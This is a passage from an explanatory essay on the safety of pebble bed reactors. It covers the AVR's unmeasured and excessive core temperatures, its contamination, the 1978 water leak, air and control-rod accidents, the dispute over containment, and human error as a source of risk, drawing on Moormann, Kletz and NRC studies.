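The operators could check only crudely, by dropping in melt-wire pebbles, like those in the 1988 cooling test, and waiting for them to come out at the bottom. They did this with 16 pebbles in 1970 and 40 in 1972. The highest reading in 1972 was 968°C, about 48 degrees above the calculated maximum. That was well below the design limit of 1,070°C for fuel surfaces, but the average outlet temperature was only 800°C at the time.

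The operators then raised the average outlet temperature to 950°C in February 1974 and changed the types of fuel and how they loaded it, all without repeating the measurement. For four months in 1976, the gas left the reactor at about 980°C. Some thermocouples had failed, and the staff were calculating the temperature from the blower speed with a wrong formula. Internal notes from 1977 mention excessive fuel temperatures. The outside experts wrote that they could not understand why nobody added more test pebbles until 1986.

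### What the melted wires showed

On 23 September 1986 the operators added 190 test pebbles, each with 20 wires that melted at temperatures from 650 to 1,280°C. The first alarming results took about 15 months to arrive. By mid-1988, 143 pebbles had come out, and nobody examined the rest. Moormann gives the results by the part of the core into which the pebbles had gone:

| Highest temperature reached | Inner core | Outer core |
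|---|---|---|
| 920–1,072°C | 35% | none |
| 1,073–1,280°C | 58% | 69% |
| Above 1,280°C | 7% | 31% |

In about 15% of the recovered pebbles, every wire had melted, so the maximum temperature is unknown. Metals with higher melting points were available, but nobody had expected to need them. Moormann estimated that the hottest fuel surfaces reached 1,320 to 1,340°C in the inner core and 1,380 to 1,420°C in the outer core.

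The size of the error depends on which prediction one uses. Moormann compared the readings with the 1,070°C calculated for the reactor's licence and found an excess of more than 200 degrees. Küppers and colleagues used the three-dimensional program, which would have predicted gas at up to 1,142°C, so their excess is about 140 degrees. The second comparison is fairer to the science of 1986, but the first better measures how far the plant was from the assumptions in its licence. Either way, the error is several times the 33-degree margin that the PBMR's designers later calculated for their worst-case accident, though the AVR's error concerned ordinary operation.

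The AVR's permission to run at 950°C lapsed, and the operators lowered the gas temperature sharply from early 1988. Thomas found no mention of the lapsed permission in the final account of the reactor, which the Association of German Engineers published as *21 Years of Successful Operation for a Future Energy Technology*. The book gave fuel temperatures of around 1,300°C but said they were no serious load for ceramic fuel.

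The fuel's performance depended most on the temperature in the core, which nobody measured for fourteen years. During that time the AVR built its reputation as a reactor that ran safely at 950°C. The reputation lasted even after the temperature was measured, and the PBMR company went on to use a test at the AVR as its main proof of safety. Moormann noted the irony that if thermometers could have survived in the core, the operators would have had to keep the gas far below 950°C from the start, and the pebble bed would never have shown the high-temperature performance that attracted later investors. Twenty-one years of operation without a disaster are some evidence of safety, but they could not show that the fuel had stayed within its limits.

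### Strontium, caesium and dust

The escaped metals are still in the AVR. Moormann cites the safety report for its dismantling, which assumes that 75,000 gigabecquerels of caesium-137 and 110,000 of strontium-90 had left the fuel by the end of operation. That is several per cent of what the core contained at any one time. Per megawatt, the contamination was more than 100,000 times that of German pressurised water reactors, although those reactors continually filter their water.

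Pebbles rubbing together had made 150 to 200 kilograms of graphite dust, partly because graphite is far less slippery in dry helium than the designers had assumed. Moormann wrote that a large fraction of the strontium and caesium was attached to this dust, which could blow out if a pipe broke. Küppers and colleagues put the share of released caesium on dust at only about 10% on average. The difference matters because caesium that has soaked into a steel surface is much less likely than dust to leave the building. Even so, 10% of the AVR's caesium is 7,500 gigabecquerels. Moormann put the limit for releasing caesium-137 in a design accident under German rules at 30 to 50 gigabecquerels, depending on the height at which it escapes.

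In the 1990s the owners estimated that dismantling the reactor would cost $20 million. By 2002, Thomas reports, the figure was $490 million. The reactor vessel had to be filled with light concrete to fix the dust in place. A water leak in 1978 had also carried some of the strontium into the soil underneath.

### Bad fuel or a hot core?

The PBMR engineers blamed the contamination on early fuel. They wrote that one batch contained too much uranium in each pebble, and its porous layer was too dense to absorb the gases, so particles broke and released caesium. They attributed the strontium to another type of fuel, made with uranium carbide. Modern fuel has neither fault, so on this account the AVR's contamination is weak evidence about a PBMR.

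Moormann agreed that the batch was bad but thought it too small to explain the total. He estimated that its 2,400 pebbles accounted for 10 to 30% of the caesium released between 1974 and 1978. Carbide fuel of about the same type had also been used in Peach Bottom, an American reactor whose temperatures were well known, and had released several orders of magnitude less strontium there. The AVR's temperature had changed, and within about 18 months of the increase to 950°C, its release of caesium and strontium had risen roughly a thousandfold.

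The timing supports Moormann on strontium. According to the expert review's list of fuels, the suspect carbide pebbles were added from April 1969, but the large release came in early 1974, when the gas got hotter. The fuel was weak and the heat exposed the weakness, so both sides are partly right. On caesium, the experts called the industry's explanation too categorical, because it ignored what researchers knew about diffusion through TRISO coatings, and thought excessive temperatures were probably a cause. But they regarded the cause of the contamination as unresolved, because six to eight types of fuel were usually in the core together and nobody had recorded where each pebble had been or how hot it got.

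### Can anyone predict a pebble bed?

The PBMR company responded that the old temperature calculations had left out *bypass flow*, helium that misses the fuel and leaves the rest of the gas to carry more heat. The company's analysts modelled the AVR with modern software, and its engineers reported "very good agreement" with the measurements. They attributed the remaining anomalies to features that a PBMR would not have, such as the graphite columns that stuck out into the core.

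Moormann accepted that bypass flow had added 40 to 70 degrees but not that it was the main cause. A bypass around the core should heat the whole bed fairly evenly, but the AVR's gas had hot streams that moved over weeks or months, about as slowly as the pebbles rearrange themselves. He suspected that the arrangement of the pebbles was responsible. A random heap is about 40% empty space, though the tightest possible packing would reduce that to 26%. Where pebbles pack more closely, there is more fuel in each litre and less gas gets through. He estimated that a compacted region of a few thousand pebbles could run several hundred degrees too hot. Fresh pebbles might also gather in one place by chance. If he was right, the problem affects pebble beds in general. The company objected that the gas readings were taken too far above the bed to support such conclusions.

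Küppers and colleagues report the company's figures for how much bypass flow raises the temperature of the hottest gas. Gas leaking through the control-rod channels adds 44 degrees, a gap behind the carbon-brick wall adds 92, and a channel along the edge of the bed adds 15. Adding all three to the 1,142°C from the three-dimensional program gives 1,293°C, just enough to melt the last wire, so bypass flow could account for everything the wires recorded. But if the gas was near 1,400°C, as Moormann's estimate implies, about 100 degrees remain unexplained. The wires can't show whether the gas got that hot, because the last one melts at 1,280°C.

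The company's model also came two decades after the measurements, and reproducing a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one, particularly when the modeller has to assume the width of gaps that nobody measured. The experts found no single cause that could explain the temperatures and thought several had probably combined. They listed neglected bypass flow and mistakes in loading the fuel, and did not rule out compacted pebbles.

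### Why the AVR closed

Moormann wrote that safety concerns were the main reason for the AVR's shutdown in 1988, citing poor protection against an outside impact and the possible effects of water in the core. The PBMR engineers replied that the AVR had finished its work. Its researchers had listed 21 final experiments in 1985 and carried out all but one, and its technical director wrote that it closed "for reasons unrelated to the plant itself". Thomas, a critic of the project, says that the decision to close came before the high temperatures were discovered. The temperatures revealed by the melted wires were therefore not the reason for the closure, though other safety concerns may have contributed.

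The company concluded too much from this, however, when it argued that the regulator would not have let the AVR continue if there had been safety problems. The regulator could not act on temperatures that nobody had measured, and once they were measured, the AVR lost its permission to run at 950°C.

After the expert review appeared, Moormann and Streich (2014) wrote in *Kugelhaufenreaktoren* that it had confirmed Moormann's suspicions on essential points. The review did confirm that parts of the core had been much too hot, that the operators had missed or neglected warnings, and that the 1,600°C limit holds only under certain conditions. It did not settle whether his explanation for the heat was right, or his estimate of how much caesium escapes from modern fuel.

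### Newer fuel

The AVR's record does not clearly show how well modern fuel holds its radioactivity, because such fuel made up only about half of the reactor's pebbles even at the end. In a later test, researchers irradiated five German pebbles of the best type at up to 1,250°C, and the share of defective particles rose more than ten times as much as they had expected. The pebbles also released caesium and silver. Moormann concluded that designers should lower the permitted temperature by 100 to 150 degrees. Freis was one of the experimenters, so this test may not be independent of the poor furnace results for hot-running pebbles.

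American results are much better. In its AGR-1 experiment, Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 TRISO particles between 2006 and 2009, and the most heavily used reached a burn-up of almost 20%. Gas measurements found no particle whose coatings had all failed. Zero failures among 300,000 means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in 100,000. The laboratory later heated samples to between 1,600 and 1,800°C, and intact silicon carbide retained nearly all the caesium. But examiners found a few particles whose silicon carbide had failed and released caesium while the carbon layers still held the gases, so a monitor that detects only gas would have missed them. In 2020 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted results from this programme as a basis for licensing reactors, within the conditions tested.

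The American company X-energy plans to use this kind of fuel in the Xe-100, a 200 MW pebble bed reactor. The fuel's particles contain uranium oxycarbide, whereas the PBMR's were to contain uranium dioxide, so the good results do not automatically apply to the PBMR. They do show that manufacturers can make particles with very few defects.

Unlike fuel in a test capsule, however, the fuel in a pebble bed moves, and nobody can fit thermometers in the core. The PBMR's fuel was to run at no more than 1,130°C. If the company's temperature predictions had been too low by as much as the AVR's were, the hottest pebbles would have run at about 1,270 to 1,340°C, above the temperature at which the best type of German fuel had begun to fail.

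## Air, water and control-rod accidents, and the omission of a gas-tight containment

Self-cooling can protect the fuel from its own decay heat, but the fuel can still fail if air or water enters the core or if the chain reaction surges. Englert, Frieß and Ramana (2017), in *Accident Scenarios Involving Pebble Bed High Temperature Reactors*, call air or water entering the core the greatest challenge to the safety of such reactors.

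A designer can eliminate such a hazard, which the IAEA calls "inherent" safety, or make it unlikely with strong pipes, valves and alarms. These often work very well, but they have a failure rate that depends on equipment and people, so they cannot support a claim that no equipment failure or human error will ever cause harm.

### Air on hot graphite

Hot graphite reacts with oxygen and gives off heat, but helium normally keeps air out of the core. After a pipe breaks and the pressure falls, air mixes into the helium, slowly at first. Eventually enough air reaches the core that the hot gas rises as in a chimney and draws in more air.

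Engineers at Jülich measured this delay in NACOK, a seven-metre column of electrically heated graphite pebbles. Craig (2001), in *Summary of the NRC Delegation Visit to Germany on Safety Aspects*, reports their result for the HTR-Modul, the German design from which the PBMR began. If the break is near the bottom of the vessel, the light helium stays trapped above it and the draught takes about 80 hours to start, which leaves time to plug the hole. With two leaks at once, the chimney effect can begin much sooner. GRS considers two simultaneous leaks relatively unlikely and places them beyond the *design basis*, the set of accidents that a plant has to withstand.

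Once the draught starts, graphite wears away quickly. In other German tests, pebbles at 900°C in a slow stream of air consumed about 200 milligrams of oxygen per square centimetre per hour. If all that oxygen formed carbon dioxide, a pebble's 5-millimetre outer shell would last about 12 hours. The silicon carbide around the particles resists oxidation far better, but the particles would lose the graphite that holds them together and slows the escape of strontium.

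The designers therefore tried to limit the supply of air. For the HTR-Modul, German analysts assumed a closed building containing 50,000 cubic metres of air, and calculated that the air would consume about 1,600 of the reactor's 500,000 kilograms of carbon. That much air could turn about 5,000 kilograms of carbon into carbon dioxide, so the analysts must have assumed something else as well, although Craig's summary interprets the lower figure as the result of all the oxygen reacting. Even 5,000 kilograms is only 1% of the total, but both figures depend on the building being closed. The loss would also be more serious if it fell mainly on the fuel, because 1,600 kilograms is the weight of the outer shells of about 19,000 pebbles.

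Another common defence is "leak before break". Tough steel pipe tends to leak noticeably before it bursts, which gives operators time to shut down. This makes large breaks rare, provided somebody notices the leak and acts on it.

Exelon, then still a partner in the PBMR, discussed the risk of air entering the reactor with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in October 2001. King (2001), in *Meeting with Exelon Generation Company, Department of Energy, and Other Interested Stakeholders*, records that Exelon considered air the most serious form of chemical attack but did not expect it to happen in the plant's lifetime. When NRC staff asked how hot the centre of a fuel pebble would get, Exelon replied, "We do not know", because the accident was beyond the design basis. King also records Exelon as saying that the reaction with air at 800°C absorbs heat. Either the speaker or the note-taker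 made a mistake, because graphite absorbs heat when it reacts with steam or carbon dioxide but releases about 33 megajoules per kilogram when it reacts with oxygen.

The PBMR company had little basis for the tiny release its safety sheet gave for this accident, unless it calculated the fuel temperature at some other time.

According to Craig, researchers at Jülich were still trying to remove the hazard in 2001. They were testing silicon carbide coatings that would stop pebbles from burning, designing vessels that could not burst, and considering using sand to block a hole. A reliable coating would nearly eliminate the hazard. The PBMR's pebbles were to have a bare graphite surface, so its designers had only made an air accident unlikely.

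### Water in the core

Water slows neutrons better than graphite does, so a little water in the core speeds up the chain reaction, but a lot slows it down because water also absorbs neutrons. Küppers and colleagues reproduce a 1976 calculation for the AVR in which reactivity rises until the core contains about 250 kilograms of water, then falls, and becomes negative above 700 kilograms.

The falling part of that curve is dangerous too, because if a core holds 500 kilograms of water and some boils away, reactivity rises, which produces more heat and boils away more water. In Nuclear Engineering International, Moormann wrote that this might begin when liquid water fills about 3% of the space between the pebbles. For the AVR's 100,000 pebbles, that is about 225 kilograms, close to the peak of the curve.

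Jochen Benecke, who reviewed the AVR for the state government in 1988, calculated that such a runaway could release 1 to 10 gigajoules and destroy the fuel and the vessel. At full power, the AVR took between 22 seconds and 4 minutes to produce that much heat, so the danger lay in releasing it almost at once. Benecke called his scenarios thought experiments and said the risk had to be taken seriously until somebody ruled them out by argument or experiment. Küppers and colleagues could not check his assumptions but had no documents that refuted him, so neither his result nor the AVR's safety against a large leak has been confirmed.

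Steam also reacts with hot graphite to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen, both of which are flammable. The added gas raises the pressure and can open the safety valves, releasing the mixture into a building full of air. The AVR's regulators limited burnable gas to 12% of the mixture, with 88% helium, so that it could not ignite however much air mixed with it.

The original PBMR had a strong defence against high-pressure water leaking into the core, because its helium drove a turbine directly and it had no steam generator. The plant still needed water for cooling, so Exelon fairly described the design as "limiting" pressurised water. "Eliminated" is also fair for the particular hazard of a burst steam generator. However, the 2009 redesign added a steam generator, which reintroduced that hazard.

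China's HTR-PM also has steam generators, with the water at higher pressure than the helium, so a leak pushes water towards the core. To guard against this, according to GRS, the steam generator sits lower than the reactor, and the operators can isolate it and release its pressure. Water could still enter the core in these designs, though this is unlikely and the quantity would be limited.

### The AVR leak of 1978

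In May 1978, about 27 cubic metres of water entered the AVR through a hole of 1 to 3 square millimetres in a tube of the steam generator above the core. Moormann suspected that the unexpectedly hot streams of gas had damaged the steam generator.

According to a reconstruction by Küppers and colleagues, there had already been three small water leaks that year, of between 1 and about 8 kilograms. An automatic system was supposed to shut the reactor down if moisture exceeded 0.01% of the gas. Each time, the staff changed the measuring range of the moisture sensors so that the system could not act, restarted the reactor and dried it out with the gas at 500°C.

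On 13 May a fault in a safety valve's controls forced the operators to shut the reactor down. Moisture rose to 0.6% the next day, and the staff changed the range again, to a setting that had no defined reading. On 16 May they restarted the reactor at 10 MW to dry it. Moisture reached as much as 2%, about 200 times the limit.

Two days later an alarm showed that a container for broken pebbles was full, although no broken pebbles were going into it. It contained water, whose high ammonium content strengthened the operators' belief that it had not come from the steam generator. They stopped the drying and shut the reactor down on 19 May, but kept using the steam generator for cooling until 23 May. They found out how much water there was only after they had pumped out the helium and opened the circuit. The water had covered about 5,000 fuel pebbles.

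The plant had a key switch for overriding the moisture protection during small leaks. The operators said they had not used it because they did not want to give up the protection entirely. TÜV, the technical inspectorate, found that the sensors on their new setting no longer provided any defined protection, yet it raised no safety objection to what the staff had done. It blamed poor instruments and operating instructions for the staff's failure to recognise the leak. The state regulator, however, wrote in July 1978 that the operators had changed the reactor's prescribed mode of operation without permission, and that it would consider whether they had committed an offence. It did not allow the reactor to restart until April 1980.

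The physical damage was slight. Nobody observed burnable gas, structural damage to the fuel or a rise in reactivity. A rough calculation suggests that reactivity stayed down because there was little steam between the pebbles. At 2% moisture and a pressure of about 10 bar, those spaces would have held less than half a kilogram of steam, compared with 250 kilograms at the peak of the curve. Most of the water had collected below the core. Moormann thought it also mattered that the hole had not grown. Küppers and colleagues cautioned that the leak could not confirm the models used for worse accidents, because the core was fairly cool and the instruments were poor.

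The licence was based on a worst case in which all four sections of the steam generator broke at once and let in 4,100 kilograms of water. In 1978, a pinhole let in more than six times as much, because nobody realised for days that the water supply needed to be cut off. The analysts had assumed that valves would cut it off promptly, and had not allowed for a slow leak that people misunderstood.

The leak also gave researchers a rare chance to measure how much radioactive material water washes off. Ashworth (1979), in *Information from the Water Ingress Accident on AVR*, estimated that the water had picked up about 14% of the iodine and 9% of the caesium deposited in the cooling circuit, though the starting amounts were uncertain. An American risk study had assumed that steam would wash off nothing. Ashworth calculated that 15% wash-off would raise the thyroid dose in one of that study's accidents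 from 1 to 15 rem. Ashworth described the core as shut down during the leak and did not mention the three days at 10 MW.

In 1999 the German authorities listed the event at level 0 on the international scale, which runs up to 7. Küppers and colleagues thought the original classification was too low even by the standards of 1978. They suggested that confidence that the reactor was "inherently safe" may have been one reason the AVR's operators reported so few incidents.

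### Pulling out the control rods

Pulling out a control rod adds reactivity, which the core can cancel by heating up. The fuel survives if the temperature needed to do this is below the temperature at which the fuel fails.

By Reitsma's figure for the fuel alone, the fuel must heat up by about 160 degrees to cancel an added 0.5% of reactivity, and by about 470 degrees to cancel 1.5%. The PBMR's hottest fuel was to run at up to 1,130°C, 470 degrees below 1,600°C. By this rough estimate, the core could withstand the sudden removal of rods that were holding back up to 1.5%. The true limit is lower, because each degree of heating cancels less reactivity as the fuel gets hotter, and a fast burst of power overshoots before it dies away.

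The HTR-10 tests added at most 0.5% reactivity, over two minutes. Moormann wrote that in current pebble bed designs a fast withdrawal of the control rods would at the very least destroy fuel elements before the reactor shut itself down. He gave no speed or amount of reactivity, so his claim is hard to compare with the tests, but they clearly do not refute it.

Pebble beds have an advantage in control-rod accidents because fresh fuel goes in continuously, so the core does not need a large reserve of reactivity for the rods to hold back. Designers can also make the rod drives slow and add a separate way to stop the reaction. The HTR-Modul had small absorber balls that could drop into channels in the reflector. According to Craig, its designers thought the balls unnecessary, but the safety assessors required them as an independent means of shutdown. The assessors' demands also led to changes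 in the rod system and raised the fuel's design temperature from 1,600 to 1,620°C.

A designer could eliminate the hazard of control-rod withdrawal by ensuring that the rods never hold back enough reactivity to overheat the fuel, however fast they come out. The designer would have to prove this for every operating state and every way a rod drive could break. Without that proof, slow drives and backup shutdown systems only make the accident unlikely.

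### A building that opens

The pebble bed's designers relied on the fuel particles, rather than a gas-tight building, to contain radioactivity. In Craig's account of the HTR-Modul, fuel below 1,620°C retains nearly all its radioactivity, so a broken pipe releases little more than what is already in the gas and on the pipes. The calculated doses outside the plant were far below the German limits.

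The same reasoning leads to a smaller emergency plan, because the plan's size depends on how much radioactivity planners expect to escape. The PBMR company drew that conclusion when it called most off-site planning obsolete. But the calculation includes only the accidents that analysts choose to count, and emergency plans are most useful in accidents that designers did not expect. An accident in which air enters the reactor adds nothing to the calculated release if it is beyond the design basis, however bad it would be.

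The two sides disagreed about whether the PBMR had a containment. Rod Krich, Exelon's director of licensing, said it did, though not of the usual kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dana Powers, an adviser to the NRC, pointed out that American power reactors had containments while government reactors making nuclear materials had confinements, and that each had advantages. Powers thought the question was whether the building would limit an accident well enough to serve as a further layer of defence.

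Moormann argued that under German dose limits a pebble bed needs a gas-tight containment, even without the AVR's excessive temperatures. He calculated that at equal power a high-temperature reactor's cooling circuit would contain about a thousand times as much caesium-137 as a pressurised water reactor's, even with the gas at only 700°C. A broken pipe could blow out radioactive dust before the fuel began to overheat. He wanted the building to be explosion-proof or filled with inert gas, in case water had produced burnable gas. He also thought designers omitted the containment to offset the expense of the core, which is large because its power density is low.

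The PBMR's engineers replied in Nuclear Engineering International that a sealed building could make an accident worse. They wrote that the first gas to escape carries little radioactivity, but a larger release may follow later if active cooling also fails. A sealed building would then still be full of hot, pressurised gas that filters could not handle. They preferred to let the first gas out through a dust filter and then close the building.

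This reply has engineering merit. Unlike steam, helium does not condense, so the pressure in a sealed building would fall only slowly and would push radioactivity out through any leak just as the fuel was getting hottest. Venting removes that pressure. This is a strong argument against a weak sealed building, but a building strong enough to hold the gas would not need to filter it.

The reply also depends on the first gas being clean, which Moormann disputed. If all the caesium on the AVR's dust had blown out at once, a filter would have had to stop more than 99% of it to meet the German limit. Good filters can do that if the burst does not damage or bypass them. The building then has to close, both to keep in the later release and to limit the air that reaches the graphite. Both the filter and the closing vent can fail. The engineers had a reasonable case for a vented building, but it depended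 on reliable equipment, which, according to the stronger safety claim, the design did not need.

### The argument over the HTR-PM

Moormann returned to the subject in 2018 in a commentary in the journal Joule, written with Scott Kemp and Ju Li of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The HTR-PM was then nearing completion in China. According to The Engineer, their main concern was that its builders had left out a leak-tight containment and a redundant active cooling system because they believed the reactor was intrinsically safe. In the press release for the commentary, *Experts voice safety concerns about new pebble-bed nuclear reactors* (2018), Moormann said that the absence of meltdowns "does not mean that a dangerous event is not possible".

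The three saw no reason for panic, but they recommended continuous monitoring, containment and cooling systems, and a long start-up period to observe the reactor. The plant did take more than two years to go from its first chain reaction to commercial operation, though possibly for other reasons. The three also objected to the plan to store used fuel in canisters above ground.

The closest thing to a technical answer came in 2024, after the HTR-PM's cooling tests. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Tsinghua University had demonstrated the plant's "inherent safety". GRS objected to such language and described the HTR-PM as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, not an inherently safe reactor. It explained the Chinese approach to containment much as the PBMR's engineers had explained theirs: the fuel particles hold in the radioactivity at first, and filters catch later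 releases once the pressure is low. The tests support the Chinese designers on cooling, since the reactors shed their heat without the active cooling system whose absence Moormann, Kemp and Li had criticized. But the tests did not involve air or water entering the core, so they do not answer the objection that the building is not gas-tight.

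## Where human error remains when the operator is designed out

People have to design, make and maintain the filters, vents and rod drives that protect a pebble bed against air, water and control-rod accidents. The same is true of the parts that work with nobody in the control room, such as the vessel and the fuel. So whether it is true that "no human error" can harm the public depends on whose errors the phrase covers.

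### Four kinds of human failure

Operators may fail to act when they should, or they may act and do the wrong thing. Designers, manufacturers and maintenance crews may make *latent errors*, which stay hidden until conditions expose them. Somebody may also damage the plant on purpose. A core that cools itself gives very different protection against each of these:

| What people do | Example at a pebble bed plant | Protection from self-cooling |
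|---|---|---|
| Operators fail to act | Nobody restores cooling after a power cut | Strong, if the temperature calculations are right |
| Operators do the wrong thing | They restart a reactor that has water in it | Only if the worst result is a loss of cooling |
| Others make latent errors | A factory produces a batch of faulty fuel | Little, and some errors weaken the cooling itself |
| Somebody causes deliberate harm | An attacker breaks open the gas circuit | Only against decay heat |

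The PBMR was best protected against operators failing to act. Its hottest fuel would have taken almost two days to reach its peak temperature and, if the calculations were right, would then have cooled without help. The core would also have tolerated some wrong actions, such as switching off the blower. But pulling out control rods, or running a reactor with water in it as the AVR's staff did in 1978, creates hazards other than decay heat.

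Deliberate harm is a separate problem because safety analysts rely on coincidences being rare. GRS has good reason to think two simultaneous leaks are unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker could make two holes. A plant can be foolproof by the IAEA's definition and still be vulnerable to sabotage.

The 1991 definitions also include "forgiving", a more modest word that suits the PBMR better. A plant is forgiving, or fault-tolerant, to the degree that it withstands mistakes, for example by heating up slowly enough to give people time to respond. The IAEA considered the word meaningful only in comparisons between two specific designs. A PBMR would have been much more forgiving of an inattentive crew than a large water-cooled reactor. That is a real advantage, but a much smaller claim than the one on Wikipedia.

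### Kletz's order of remedies

Trevor Kletz, whose work on chemical plants gave the IAEA its idea of inherent safety, applied the idea to reactors in Nuclear Engineering International in the early 2000s. He ranked the ways of dealing with a hazard, using fire as his example. The best is to remove the hazard by replacing the flammable material or keeping so little of it that a leak hardly matters. If that is impossible, engineers can add passive protection such as fire insulation. Nobody has to switch insulation on, but it may fall off, or an inspector may remove it and not put it back. An automatic water spray is worse because it can fail or be neglected, and a spray that an operator has to turn on is the worst option. Kletz complained that some companies go through these options in the wrong order because it is cheaper to write an instruction than to rebuild a plant.

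Kletz's main example is the manufacture of nitroglycerine. In an old method, workers stirred about a tonne of explosive mixture in a large pot and watched its temperature. They sat on one-legged stools so that they would fall over if they dozed off, but the pots still sometimes exploded. He thought most engineers would have covered the pot with instruments and automatic valves. The plant would then have depended on everyone who designed, made, installed, tested and maintained the new equipment instead of the worker on the stool, and Kletz wrote that "these people also make errors."

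The nitroglycerine engineers asked instead why the pot had to be so big. The chemicals react quickly, and only the mixing was slow. They built a small device in which a fast stream of acid creates a partial vacuum that sucks in the glycerine, and the two mix almost at once. The material spends two minutes in the reactor instead of 120, and the reactor holds about a kilogram. If the acid stops flowing, the glycerine stops too, without relying on a controller that could fail. An explosion is still possible, but a blast wall of reasonable size can protect the operator.

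With so little explosive in the reactor, a mistake does less harm, whoever makes it. Kletz's account of the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India suggests that the same is true of deliberate harm. A leak of methyl isocyanate killed more than 2,000 people there. Sabotage may have started it, and the plant's protective equipment was not in working order. But the factory had no need to store 100 tonnes of the chemical, which was only an intermediate. If the factory had used it as fast as it made it, there would have been only a few kilograms in a pipe. That would have limited the damage from a saboteur, a careless operator or a neglectful maintenance crew, and none of the other remedies protects against all three.

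Kletz considered the high-temperature gas reactor planned for South Africa the most promising of the inherently safer designs. Its fuel withstands high temperatures, and its core has a large surface area for its volume, so decay heat escapes by radiation and conduction. But he would not call it inherently safe, because "nothing is", and he noted that somebody would still have to store or process its spent fuel.

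The PBMR design is accurately described as "inherently safer". Because the reactor still had to shed its decay heat, its cooling belongs in Kletz's category of passive protection. Graphite conducts heat without any equipment that a maintenance crew could forget to switch on. The PBMR would have depended much less on its operators than other plants do, and more on the people who calculated its temperatures and made its fuel.

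### Errors made before the reactor started

Pebbles have to slide past each other as they move down through the core, and the AVR's designers made the basic mistake of assuming that graphite is slippery by nature. As Moormann explained in Nuclear Engineering International, researchers had discovered in 1948 that graphite is slippery only when there is enough moisture or, less effectively, oxygen around it. A pebble bed's operators have to keep both out, because moisture and oxygen corrode hot graphite. Without either, friction is four times as high and the pebbles wear up to 10,000 times as fast.

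The AVR started up 19 years after that discovery. Experiments with pebble beds outside the reactor had not exposed the mistake, because researchers ran them all under the low-friction conditions that the designers had wrongly assumed. The error became obvious only after some years of operation, when the staff found large amounts of dust and had trouble moving pebbles through the handling equipment. Pebbles also spent markedly different times in the core than calculated. This matters for safety because a pebble that stays too long becomes too heavily used and holds its radioactivity less well.

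The larger THTR-300 had similar trouble. Its pebbles moved mostly down the middle of the core and hardly at all near the edge, and the middle became hotter than expected. Moormann thought the resulting streams of hot gas probably caused the damage inspectors found in metal parts of the gas duct after the equivalent of less than a year at full power. Operators did not cause the mistake about friction and could not have corrected it from the control room.

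Manufacturers can make latent errors too, as the AVR's faulty batch of fuel showed. The PBMR's safety would have depended heavily on its fuel factory. A core of 360,000 pebbles with 15,000 particles each contains 5.4 billion particles. If 0.01% of the uranium lay outside intact coatings, which is slightly worse than the best AVR fuel, that uranium would equal the contents of 540,000 particles. Inspectors cannot examine every particle, so they have to judge the fuel from samples. In 2009, Moormann listed reliable quality control for fuel among the tasks developers still had to complete.

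### An operating mistake at the THTR-300

On 4 May 1986, eight days after the Chernobyl explosion, the THTR-300 released radioactive dust into the air. The economics ministry of the German state where the reactor stood later reviewed the event for the state parliament (Wirtschaftsministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2016). It reported the nuclear regulator's finding that somebody had incorrectly operated the equipment that feeds pebbles into the core, causing a drive to malfunction. The release quickly used up most of the plant's six-month allowance for radioactive aerosols. The operating company told the regulator on 8 May, although the ministry says the company had no legal duty to do so, and the authorities recorded the event as being of minor importance for safety.

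The ministry reviewed the files again because a former employee of the engineering firm Brown, Boveri & Cie had said that the release was deliberate and that those responsible hoped Chernobyl's fallout would hide it. Officials questioned the operating company, a former shift leader, two retired regulators and a former technical expert. They also telephoned the former employee, who repeated the claim but could offer no further evidence. An operating mistake therefore remains the documented explanation.

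The release seems to have left little radioactive material around the plant. The Bundesregierung's *Erhöhte Strahlenbelastung in der Umgebung des THTR am 21. Mai 1986* (1986), the federal government's reply to members of parliament, describes several rounds of soil and grass sampling near the plant up to early June. The samples contained only the mixture of radioactive substances typical of Chernobyl, and nothing specific to the THTR-300. The Chernobyl fallout could have masked a small deposit from the plant, but probably not a large one.

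This case shows that human error can make a pebble bed release radioactivity. The release stayed within the plant's limit, so the case does not disprove the narrower claim about accidents that harm the public. Passive cooling was irrelevant because the core had not overheated. A pebble bed needs machinery to move fuel in and out while the reactor runs, and people can misuse that machinery however well the core cools itself.

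### Latent errors in American plants

Two German reactors provide too few cases to show how common latent errors are, but American water-cooled plants provide more. The NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, prepared at a government laboratory in Idaho and published in 2002, covers 48 incidents, almost all from 1992 to 1997. Each had raised the calculated probability of core damage to at least about one in 100,000. The researchers set aside 11 incidents in which people had played no direct part and looked for errors in the other 37.

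The incidents involved 270 identified errors, about seven per incident. An *active error* either starts an incident or happens during the response to it. Latent errors outnumbered active ones by four to one, and every incident involved at least one latent error. Errors in design or design changes appeared in 81% of the incidents, maintenance errors in 76%, and operations errors in 54%.

For 23 of the incidents, the researchers also calculated how much of the added risk came from people:

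human share = (risk from human-caused failures − normal risk) / (risk from all failures − normal risk)

People accounted for most of the added risk in the 23 incidents. The NRC report gives their average share as 62%. That looks too low, because the report's own list gives a share of 100% for at least 18 of the incidents, which puts the simple average near 90%.

In 41% of the 37 incidents, the plant's staff had not responded properly to bad trends, warnings from the industry or design problems. Kletz gives a small example from an American nuclear site, where a water pipe inside a building froze and burst, then did so again three years later. The second time, the basement flooded, and two 15-cubic-metre tanks floated and lifted the ceiling by half a metre.

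These figures do not apply directly to a pebble bed. The researchers chose incidents in which human performance seemed important, so the study does not measure the share of all incidents that people cause. Water-cooled plants also have far more pumps, valves and generators for people to neglect. Of the 37 incidents, 41% involved a partial or complete loss of electrical power, 22% a loss of emergency cooling and 19% a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. A working pebble bed should tolerate such losses for days because it cools passively, so many of these latent errors would have been harmless in one. Passive cooling would not have protected against errors in the fuel, the temperature calculations or the parts that keep out air and water.

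In all 37 incidents in the study, the operating crew brought the plant to a safe state. The study measured only the harm that people do, and it warns that its results do not show how much people reduce risk.

### The Th-100 calculation

Five years after the PBMR lost its funding, Visagie (2015), a South African master's student, tried to show by calculation that human error could not endanger the Th-100, a 100 MW thorium-fuelled pebble bed design from Steenkampskraal Thorium Limited. The study, *Evaluation and verification of an architecture suitable for a multi-unit control room*, aimed to let one control room run several reactors, as a first step towards employing fewer operators. Visagie concluded that "human error cannot have a negative influence on the safety of the reactor".

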